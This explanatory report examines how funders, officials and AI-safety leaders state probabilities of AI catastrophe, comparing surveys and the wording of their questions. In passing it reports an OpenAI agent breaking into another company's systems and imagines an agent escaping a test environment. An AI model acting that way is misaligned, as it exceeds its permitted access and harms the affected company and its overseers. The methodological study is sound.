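# Eliciting and summarising decision-makers' probability estimates of AI risk

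## What a central estimate is and why decision-makers' estimates are recorded

A central estimate of AI risk is a person's single best guess at the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a specified catastrophe. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published one in an announcement written by Nick Beckstead. He estimated a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its future potential because it lost control of advanced AI, assuming someone builds such AI by 2070. The fund offered prizes for analysis that moved the figure far enough up or down, because a different figure could have changed how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

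Grantmakers, officials and legislators regularly act on beliefs of this kind, but most never state a number. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser observe in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that national security experts weigh high-stakes decisions using vague assessments of probability, and that defenders of this practice often argue that precise figures could bias analysts or the people they advise. Since 2022, a small body of work has tried to obtain the numbers. Some of it uses elicitation, a set procedure for getting a person to state a probability and the reasons for it. Two funders have published their own figures and asked for arguments against them. Trackers of what members of Congress say publicly about AI have no figures to work with.

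### Credence, range and disagreement

Beckstead described the 15% as the betting odds he would consider fair, rather than the output of a detailed statistical model. He would be roughly indifferent between betting for the proposition at those odds and betting against it. Philosophers call this kind of degree of belief a credence. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A person with a credence of 15% would buy the ticket at any price below $15 and sell it at any price above. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, so here the ticket only serves to define the number.

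A central estimate doesn't show how sure the person is of it. People can report this directly when they estimate a quantity, such as the year a technology will arrive. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked US security practitioners for their 10th, 50th and 90th percentile years. The 10th percentile is the year by which the respondent sees a 10% chance that the technology will exist, and a wider gap between that year and the 90th percentile means the respondent is less sure.

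For a one-off event, the range is harder to interpret because the probability already expresses uncertainty. "15%, but anywhere from 5% to 40%" makes most sense as a forecast that the speaker's own estimate would probably stay within that range after another month of reading, or after hearing the best opposing case. Two people can both say 50%, one about a coin they have tossed a thousand times and the other about a question they first heard a minute ago, but only the second expects their estimate to change. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from an analyst's confidence in it. They divide confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the responsiveness of the judgment to new information.

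Disagreement between people is different from one person's uncertainty, but it is often written the same way, as a range of percentages. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large grantmaker that ran a successor to the Future Fund's contest, reported that its judges' credences on nearly the same question ran from about 5% to about 50%. That range covers the best guesses of several people, any one of whom may have been quite sure. The same applies to the security practitioners, whose median answer for the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75%.

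The two kinds of spread call for different remedies. Suppose every member of a ten-person committee estimates 20% but considers anything from 5% to 50% plausible. On a second committee, five members say 1%, five say 39%, and none expects to change their estimate. Both committees average 20%. The first committee's members agree but lack evidence, so they should probably pay for research. For the second committee, the useful step is to find out what the two camps disagree about. Until they do, policy will depend on who chairs the committee.

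### What the number is a probability of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, but definitions vary. Beckstead asked readers to imagine a world in which a computer program could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, and he counted AGI as built once AI powered a transformation as profound as that world would undergo. Open Philanthropy meant AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about "AGI-like" systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and set no price. A system that matched experts in every subject but cost $1,000 an hour to run could therefore meet Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition but not Beckstead's or Open Philanthropy's.

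An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second half covers outcomes that people survive, which on most readings would include a world where everyone lives comfortably under the rule of machines but humanity can never again choose its own course. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot regain command of them. Beckstead listed separately the danger that a few people use AI to seize power, so his 15% does not cover disasters that people cause deliberately with AI that obeys them.

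His figure is also a conditional estimate, meaning it assumes that something else happens first. Multiplying it by the probability of that condition gives an unconditional probability. Someone who thinks AGI by 2070 is 50% likely, and that catastrophe is 15% likely in that case, should put 7.5% on a catastrophe that comes about this way. Mistaking the 15% for the unconditional probability would double the estimate.

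In online debate, people often compress all of this into "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objected that the term doesn't specify the deadline, the condition or the event. One speaker may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, another the chance that it does so within two centuries, and a third the chance that everyone dies shortly after someone builds a superintelligence. Some people include nuclear war and climate change. King added that a speaker may be reporting either what their own reasoning suggests or what they believe after allowing for other people's opinions, and the two can differ widely.

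A commenter on King's post shows how badly this vagueness can mislead. Two people both expect AI to take power away from humanity, and neither expects it to kill everyone. One counts the loss of power as doom and answers 90%. The other counts only extinction, answers 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. They seem to disagree about what will happen, but they actually disagree about whether the benefits of AI justify losing power, which they never discuss. This confusion arises easily. When *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of an online forum, about 80% of the 21 who answered did not count disempowerment as doom, although writers on existential risk generally class it as an existential catastrophe. Answers from 21 volunteers cannot establish what most people mean by the word, but they do show that people who follow the subject do not share one meaning.

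Better definitions would not resolve every complaint. In the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant compared a credence to an arithmetic mean. Two people who report the same mean may have averaged entirely different numbers, yet they will believe that they agree. That is a good reason to record the reasoning along with the figure, especially the cruxes, which are the questions whose answers would substantially change the person's estimate.

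### Whose beliefs, and why theirs

Decision-makers here are people who allocate money or set rules that affect AI, such as grantmakers, officials and legislators. Surveys of them are much less common than surveys of AI researchers or the public. A researcher's estimate interests outsiders mainly as evidence about AI, so it matters much less if the researcher is a poor forecaster. A decision-maker's estimate is evidence about what they are likely to do, even if it is wrong. For example, if the head of a budget committee thinks the risk is one in a million, that belief helps explain how the committee allocates money.

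Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give a similar reason for surveying security practitioners. Developers build the technology, but practitioners and policymakers decide how governments adopt and govern it. If they misunderstand what AI can do, they may rely on it too much in one area and dismiss it in another.

The two groups' beliefs are not independent. Beckstead wrote that he was sympathetic to an analysis by Joe Carlsmith and found its estimates reasonable, if perhaps somewhat low. He added that he would probably revise his views if someone persuaded him that the probabilities Carlsmith gave to his premises were badly off. Open Philanthropy named Carlsmith's work among the writings that broadly represented its judges' views. When two funders rely on the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and a mistake in the report can affect how both spend their money. It is also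 not always clear whose belief a published figure represents. Beckstead noted that the numbers were his own and did not necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or the fund's donors.

A decision-maker's estimate of AI risk can change which programme gets funded. Suppose a foundation has $20 million and two ways to spend it. A health programme would save 4,000 lives. A safety programme would remove one thousandth of the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. If the foundation's director puts the risk at 1%, the safety programme would save 0.01 × 0.001 × 100 million = 1,000 lives in expectation, so the director would fund the health programme. The two programmes save the same number of lives in expectation if the risk is 4%, and at 10% the safety programme would save 10,000, so the director would fund it instead.

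On these assumptions, directors at 5% and 50% make the same choice, while directors at 3% and 5% make different ones, so precision matters most near the threshold. The range around the estimate also matters. A director at 3% who can imagine ending up anywhere between 0.5% and 15% has some reason to pay for more research before choosing, but a director who is sure of staying between 2% and 3.5% has no such reason. The "one thousandth" is also a guess. If the safety programme removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 40%, and neither 1% nor 10% would justify the grant.

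Real decisions rarely follow from the estimate alone. An official who puts the risk at 20% may have no authority to act on it, or may accept that risk to stay ahead of a rival country. A person's risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept in return for a stated benefit, and finding it out takes a separate question.

### Persuasion, critique and calibration

People keep records of these estimates for three purposes, and each purpose asks something different of the record.

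Persuading people depends on knowing where they stand and why. *In partial defence of p(doom)* offers a blunt rule for talking to people who build AI at the leading companies. Under this rule, someone who puts p(doom) below 1% probably does not know the arguments and needs the situation explained. Someone who says 80% already accepts the broad picture, so the conversation can turn to what a person in that job should do. The rule is too simple for low answers, since people can know the arguments well and reject them, but even a rough number helps in deciding what to discuss.

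People with the same central estimate may need different arguments to change their minds. Suppose two officials both put the risk of catastrophe from AGI by 2070 at 2%. The first thinks AGI has a 4% chance of arriving by then and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it does (0.04 × 0.5). The second puts these chances at 80% and 2.5% (0.8 × 0.025). Evidence of rapid technical progress could greatly raise the first official's estimate. The second already expects that progress, and would need to hear why control might fail.

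Critics need the record to contain a definite claim they can challenge. An essay arguing that the true risk is 10% is a serious challenge to a funder whose estimate is 50%, but a modest correction to one whose estimate is 15%. A critic who knows only that the funder is "concerned about AI" cannot tell which essay to write. Beckstead said he wanted outside scrutiny because he thought it quite possible that the fund's whole interest in AI was a misguided sideshow. A stated estimate also lets the funder say which criticisms were effective. Open Philanthropy gave a $75,000 prize to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 project of the Forecasting Research Institute, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own AI worldview.

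Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 15% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 15% likely come true. Testing calibration requires many forecasts, each with an exact number and a date by which the answer will be known. It doesn't require the forecasters' reasons, though these are important for persuasion. The test is useful because decision-makers can be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed some 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by about 1,900 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. According to Dartmouth's summary of the work, *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true only about 60% of the time.

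A researcher could check those statements. Beckstead's 20% for AGI by 1 January 2043 can eventually be scored as part of a set of forecasts. His 15% is much harder to score because it applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, it sets no deadline for the catastrophe, and nobody would be left to score it if the worst version happened.

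## Surveys that reached funders and officials, and what they found

Few decision-makers publish an estimate as Beckstead did, so the only way to learn what the rest believe is to ask them. Surveys of them differ widely in who answered, who paid and whether respondents gave a probability. The most comprehensive is the AI Risk Barometer, the survey behind Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report, in which 111 US national security professionals answered more than 70 questions in 2026.

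### Choosing respondents and getting them to answer

Two surveys of AI researchers show how far results can diverge even when both teams think they are asking the same group. AI Impacts, a research group, invited about 20,000 researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half of those who answered put it at 5% or more, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A team at University College London questioned more than 4,000 researchers and concluded that they were not concerned about an existential threat, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

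Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, but wording also affects who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received the AI Impacts invitation, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If enough researchers decline for the same reason, a selection effect will make the survey's estimates higher than those of the profession as a whole.

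Anyone surveying decision-makers also has to work out who really makes the decisions. At a foundation, the donor may approve every large grant while a junior programme officer chooses which proposals the donor sees. In government, serving officials can act on their beliefs, while former officials, such as retired generals, can only advise. Former officials are probably easier to recruit because they can speak more freely, but their answers are weaker evidence of what a government will do next.

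The best method is to invite everyone on a complete list, such as the members of a parliament, or a random selection from it. Nobody keeps such a list of people who shape AI policy in national security, so surveyors rely on convenience sampling (inviting people they can reach) and snowball sampling (asking those people to suggest others). A personal introduction often gets a response when a stranger's email would not, but people tend to suggest colleagues who read the same reports and share their interests.

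García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefing more than 70 UK parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. A briefing would be a good occasion to ask a legislator for a probability, provided that the briefer asked before making the case. An answer given afterwards would partly reflect the persuasiveness of the briefing and the legislator's politeness.

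Promising anonymity makes it easier to get an estimate but makes the estimate less useful. An official who says in confidence that the risk is 40% needn't worry about headlines, but nobody outside the survey team can ask that official for reasons or check in 2030 whether the estimate has changed. Attributed estimates allow both, although people willing to put their names to a number are unlikely to be typical.

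### The AI Risk Barometer

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran the Barometer with the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped design the questions and employs two of the report's four authors. The Future of Life Institute, an AI policy organisation, funded it. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and by referral. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in interviews and the others online. IST offered $150 for a task it expected to take 30 to 50 minutes. It kept the answers confidential and published only totals and unattributed quotations.

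The respondents were unusually senior, and included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. About 87% had worked or still worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Of these, 47% had served in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress (including its staff and support agencies). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report results separately for current and former officials, so it is unclear whether current officials are more or less worried than former ones.

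They were also unusually interested in AI. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. That makes them a reasonable group to ask about AI policy, but a poor guide to what a typical colonel or diplomat thinks. In the report's foreword, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan describe the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". But a larger sample recruited through the same networks would reduce random error, not this bias. The report acknowledges that the sample probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

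About 29 respondents, or 26%, gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Another 239 invited people did not complete the survey. If they were half as likely to give such an answer, the share among everyone invited would be about 17%. The share would be 8% if none of them would have given that answer, and 77% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey data alone cannot rule them out.

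The project's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced the project that same month. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) linked the sponsor's support to its commitment to educating policymakers about the security implications of AGI. IST's stated policy is that its funders do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. A sponsor's interests can still influence which subjects a survey covers, and perhaps who agrees to take part. A critic of AI regulation might well decline an invitation that mentions the Future of Life Institute.

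The table gives the main forecasts. "ASI-like" systems are those whose knowledge and intelligence significantly surpass those of humans in all domains.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When AGI-like systems will emerge | Median best guess 2032; 80% of respondents expected them by 2035; median year for 90% confidence 2040 |
| When AGI-like systems will give way to ASI-like ones | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
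| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 40% of respondents said 5% or more; 26% said 10% or more |
| Probability that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority said below 1% |

The year 2040 in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, is the median of the respondents' 90th percentile years. This means that about half of the respondents were at least 90% confident of AGI by 2040, not that 90% of them expect AGI by then.

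A person's 10th percentile year should never be later than their 50th, nor their 50th later than their 90th, but 17 people gave years that broke this rule. The team kept their best guesses and discarded their outer years, so the 2040 figure comes from at most 94 people. Two more people gave the three years in exactly reverse order, which the team treated as a labelling mistake and corrected. About one in six of these experienced professionals, who had agreed to a long survey on AI, could not give consistent percentiles without help, so the best guesses are probably more reliable than the ranges.

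Respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. Several wrote that their timelines had shortened in recent months. Many also wrote that the government has no process for turning a warning into a decision, which would be a problem whether or not reliable warning signs appear.

In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says the survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and closed just before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the incidents would have influenced the results. Surveying the same people again would show by how much, but results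 from a new sample might differ simply because different people answered.

### How the findings changed in the retelling

The median probability given for loss of control was 33%, so half of those who answered gave that figure or a higher one. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release misreported this as a share of people, stating that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". If that were correct, the other two thirds could all have given estimates close to zero, but 87% of those who answered gave at least 10%.

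The result was overstated even more at the launch event, where Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought this would probably not happen. An adviser from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made a similar mistake about biological weapons. She said that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk and that another 33% expected it to within two to three years, which adds up to 103%. According to the report, 33% thought it already did and 37% expected it to within that time, for a total of 70%. Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons.

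The wording of the question also changed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it as the probability that AI "operates outside human control", while the press release adds that there would be no way to regain control. An AI agent that escapes a test environment for an afternoon would meet the first description but not the second.

Most respondents cannot have thought that loss of control usually leads to mass death. The typical estimate for loss of control within ten years was 33%, but 60% did not give even a 5% chance to a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050, although that question covered a period more than a decade longer. Respondents may have been thinking of smaller incidents, or of a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. When they ranked threats to national security, 39% put humans gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three. An official worried about this may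 want rules about which decisions people must keep, and may see little use in preparing for a sudden disaster.

### Estimated risk and acceptable risk

IST took the idea for the Barometer from the physicist Arthur Compton. In 1942, during the development of the atomic bomb, Compton had to consider whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In their foreword, Reiner and Shanahan write that he had to put a number on the odds and then decide whether to proceed. They wanted a "Compton Constant" for AI that would include both the probability of catastrophe and how policymakers weigh that probability against the technology's benefits.

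The comparison is limited because physicists could calculate whether the reaction Compton asked about would sustain itself. No equation gives the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050, so the Barometer collected opinions. Still, anyone in Compton's position needs to set a risk tolerance as well as estimate the risk, and most surveys collect only the estimate.

The Barometer asked respondents how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from AI leadership. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit, which leaves about 15% between 1% and 5%. Among those who named a limit, roughly two thirds set it below 5%.

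Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with their estimate of the risk. Their headline result is that 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable, but this covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them (45%) estimated a risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16%) in the same range, and 22 (39%) in a lower range. The 61% is therefore 34 people, or just under a third of all 111 respondents, although the foreword refers to "a majority of respondents".

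The answers from the nine people in the middle are ambiguous because respondents chose from ranges. Someone who picked 1% to 5% for both could have estimated a risk of 2% and accepted up to 4%, or the reverse. So the share of the 56 who thought the risk exceeded their limit is between 45% and 61%. The report's discussion of key findings goes further, stating that most respondents believe current risks already exceed their own threshold.

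The 61% figure seems to reflect low tolerance for risk at least as much as high estimates of it, so it does not show that these professionals expect a disaster. Only 40% gave a probability of at least 5%, so the median estimate appears to be below 5%. For a majority to put the risk at or above the most they would accept, many must have set limits lower still, and their answers on tolerance confirm that they did. A respondent who puts the risk at 2% and would accept no more than 1% counts towards the 61%, as does one who puts it at 50% and would accept 20%.

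If the 40% is a share of everyone who answered, including people who chose "unsure", and more than a fifth chose "unsure", then the median among those who named a figure would be slightly above 5%. This could well be the case, given how few people gave concrete answers to both questions. The limits would still be low, so the broader point would not change.

Someone may think the risk exceeds their limit and still not want to stop. Suppose an official would accept a 1% risk, but estimates the risk at 4% if the United States keeps leading in AI and 6% if the country slows down and a rival takes over. By those estimates, slowing down would increase a risk that is already above the official's limit. Asking how much risk is acceptable "in exchange for" AI leadership doesn't capture this comparison unless respondents also say what they expect to happen without that leadership.

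The respondents' policy preferences suggest that many of them reasoned this way, or that they had not thought of their limit as a rule for action. When the Barometer asked about the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety. The foreword describes this as a preference "already tilted toward caution", but among 111 respondents, only about three more people leaned towards safety than towards speed. A legislator who hears that most security experts find the risk unacceptable would probably expect much more support for slowing down.

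### The Summit on Existential Security

People who lead work on AI risk gave much higher estimates in a survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small, invitation-only event for leaders in the field. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers collected attendees' estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They published, without names, the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to make them public.

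The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. By contrast, most of the security professionals either put the probability of the catastrophe they were asked about below 5% or gave no figure. The Summit's question covered a longer period and included disempowerment without deaths, so one would expect higher answers. Some attendees distinguished extinction from disempowerment in their comments, and one put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

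The two groups largely agreed about when AGI will arrive. The median Summit attendee saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and the security professionals' median best guess was 2032. The definitions differ (the Summit organisers defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy), but later expected dates probably don't explain why the security professionals are less worried. The groups probably disagree about what happens after AGI arrives. Summit attendees who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

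The organisers also asked where the field should direct its resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. Those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more spending on misaligned AI, while those who expected AGI later tended to want less. Of 14 sub-fields considered for significant new investment, advocacy and policy work ranked near the top and technical safety research ranked tenth.

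One reader objected that the process could hardly have produced a different result. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then given them memos to read, including several by prominent members of the community that argued for more attention to human power grabs. They then polled the attendees and presented the result as the view of leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. The critic estimated that those invited represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

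The organiser who replied agreed that a summit on existential risk selects for people who believe in it, and that some attendees had read the memos and agenda before answering. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at first, and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about human power grabs did well in the voting, while some that the organisers had promoted did not. The organiser lacked full data but thought many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, and considered the effect real but smaller than the critic suggested.

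The critic's point about reading material applies mainly to the spending question, because the disputed memos argued about priorities. It is less clear that they would have moved anyone's estimate of total risk from, say, 10% to 25%. Comparing people who answered before the memos appeared with those who answered after would help settle this, if the survey software recorded when each person responded. The invitation list is a bigger problem for the 25% figure. People who think AGI is distant or AI risk is exaggerated have little reason to build a career in existential security, so few of them would be invited.

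Another reader had almost the opposite complaint, that the Summit was too broad. An event of that size mixes a few people whose ideas guide the field with many who follow them, and a median gives them all equal weight. This reader asked whether the strongest critics within each school of thought were invited, including people who want to halt AI development and academic specialists in machine learning. Neither typical attendees nor leading intellectuals are quite the right people to ask when predicting where money will go. The published results do not separate grantmakers from researchers and campaigners, so they don't show what the funders among them believe.

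### Bensinger's survey of 2021

An earlier survey shows how much a few respondents can change the result. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. He first planned to ask only technical safety researchers, but later added Open Philanthropy staff and researchers in strategy and forecasting on a colleague's advice. This made it one of the first surveys of its kind to include staff of a major funder.

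Both questions asked for the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first gave the cause as too little technical research on AI safety, and the second as AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, about 38% of those asked. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Bensinger published the individual answers without names, but with affiliations for all except the 17 people who chose not to give one.

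Because he published the answers in this form, readers could check how each organisation's staff affected the average. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%, compared with about 28% for the other 22. Including the MIRI staff raises the mean to about 37%. They were only slightly overrepresented, making up 15% of those invited and 19% of those who named an employer. But their answers were so much higher on average that a small change in how many of them took part would noticeably move the overall mean.

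A comparable survey from 2020 drew 75 respondents from an overlapping but wider set of organisations, and only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean 23%. These estimates were lower than in Bensinger's survey, although the question also covered deliberate misuse of AI and so should have produced higher answers. The difference in the share of MIRI staff can explain only part of this gap, because the surveys also differed in format. Bensinger suspected that results depend heavily on which organisations a surveyor includes, and gave this as one reason for running his survey.

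He also checked whether eager respondents had skewed the results. Some recipients got the survey on the first or second day, and others got it two weeks later. About 30% of the first group replied and named an employer, compared with about 28% of the last. This suggests that people who received the survey later were not much less willing to take part. The comparison provides no information about people who never replied.

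The survey also tested Bensinger's prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by unsolved technical safety problems. Of the 19 respondents who fitted his description, 11 (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since he first made the prediction in 2017, but he also took the result as evidence against his claim. If someone who works in a small field can misjudge his peers by this much, outsiders' impressions of what funders or the Pentagon think deserve even less trust.

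In the discussion that followed, one researcher recalled giving lower probabilities than usual to people who might find high ones off-putting, and noticing only after doing so twice. The same person had felt uneasy about answering 65% in the 2020 survey, expecting well-regarded colleagues to say 10%, even though the survey was probably anonymous. If many people do this, published estimates will be too low. Bensinger's results fit this theory, since they were higher than most estimates individuals had given publicly. But another participant pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than his. Anonymity may make people more willing to give high estimates, but it does not explain the whole difference.

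The written comments had their own selection effect, because respondents who gave high probabilities were much more likely to explain them. Bensinger could not identify why. Anyone who read only the comments would think the group more pessimistic than it was. Surveyors who want the reasoning behind every answer may get the fewest explanations from people who give low estimates, such as 2%. Asking everyone for at least one reason would reduce the problem but lose some busy respondents.

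### Elected officials and civil servants

None of these surveys set out to sample legislators. The largest surveys of elected officials on AI were of local officials across the United States, with 524 respondents in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. They included officials elected in counties, municipalities and townships, but nobody from state or federal government.

The timing was useful because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds. The researchers asked officials about AI's effects on their own communities and on the country between 2025 and 2050, and about specific regulatory policies. Most officials expected AI to create significant risks for society over the coming decades. These surveys probably come closer to the views of ordinary politicians than the Barometer does, because they had about five times as many respondents and didn't require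 them to work on AI. But the surveys are more than three years old, and county commissioners have little influence over how companies develop advanced AI.

Pollsters have mostly asked national legislators about their attitudes to AI rather than for probability estimates. In June 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed members of the UK Parliament, and Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported that 44% felt optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. These answers don't show how likely MPs think a catastrophe is, since an optimistic MP might still put the risk at 10% and a pessimistic one might be thinking only of job losses.

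No survey from 2025 or 2026 is known to have asked a defined sample of legislators or civil servants for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The nearest match is a January 2026 poll by the research firm Povaddo of 301 policy professionals in the United States and the European Union. Povaddo's *THE TIPPING POINT IS HERE* (2026) reported that 41% of the Americans and 29% of the Europeans believed AI poses an existential threat to humanity. Support for stronger regulation was higher, at 92% and 70% respectively.

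These respondents, drawn from Povaddo's own panel of more than 10,000 policy and business leaders, included lawmakers, their staff, advocates and analysts. The published summary doesn't give separate figures for each group. Povaddo funded the survey without a campaign group's backing, but it sells the full report for $500 and benefits from results that attract attention. With about 150 people on each side of the Atlantic, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points, so the 12-point difference on existential threat is barely large enough to suggest a real difference.

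The bigger difficulty is that agreeing that AI "poses an existential threat" does not imply a particular probability. A staffer who puts the risk at 1% might agree because any real chance of extinction is a threat. A colleague who puts it at 5% might disagree because extinction will probably not happen. The staffer would then wrongly appear to think the risk is higher than the colleague does.

An Australian exercise came closer to measuring likelihood, but it surveyed a different group. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes how 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five national-scale threats from AI, using the method of the UK government's National Risk Assessment. Civil servants already know that method, so they might be more comfortable with it than with a bare question about the end of humanity, but nobody appears to have tried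 it with them.

The Barometer is therefore still the best available source on people with experience in national government, including the legislature. About 16 of its respondents had worked in or for Congress, but the published results do not show how they answered.

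## Wording the question so that answers can be compared

A question about AI risk has five parts: the event, its cause, the deadline, any condition, and the form of the answer. Survey designers and funders have made different choices about each part, so their figures can't be compared directly.

### Four questions side by side

The table lists four questions that funders, AI safety leaders and security professionals have answered. For the Barometer, it shows the question about mass deaths. "Deadline" means the date by which the catastrophe must happen to count.

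| | Future Fund 2022 | Open Philanthropy 2023 | Summit survey 2026 | AI Risk Barometer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction, or drastic loss of future potential | "Existential catastrophe", with no definition | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | More than 10 million deaths |
| Cause | Loss of control of AGI | Loss of control over an AGI system | None named | AI |
| Deadline | None | None | Before 2100 | Before 2050 |
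| Condition | AGI by 2070 | AGI by 2070 | None | None |
| Answer format | One percentage, as fair betting odds | Percentages, published as a range | A percentage | A choice of ranges |
| Answer | 15% | About 5% to about 50% | Median 25% | 26% of respondents chose 10% or more |

The figures in the bottom row can't be compared with one another, because one official with consistent views could give a different answer to each of the four questions. She might think there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 20% chance that people lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. That makes 10% overall, and she expects nine of those ten points to fall before 2100. She adds six points for extinction or disempowerment before 2100 from everything else, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or an AGI built after 2070, which brings the total before 2100 to 15%. She thinks most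 of this danger comes after 2050, and gives only a 2% chance that AI kills 10 million people before then.

She would answer 20% to the Future Fund and to Open Philanthropy, 15% to the Summit organisers, and "1% to under 5%" in the Barometer. Her answers differ by a factor of ten although her beliefs stay the same.

### The event and its cause

The probability people give depends heavily on how bad the event must be. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and members of the public a new set of questions every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100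 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

The panel also estimated the probability of a far larger AI-related catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people, or 80 times the Barometer's threshold) within five years. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2050 at between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI advances. The median expert's view could therefore be reported as either "AI will probably cause a disaster by 2050" or "AI will almost certainly not cause a catastrophe by 2050".

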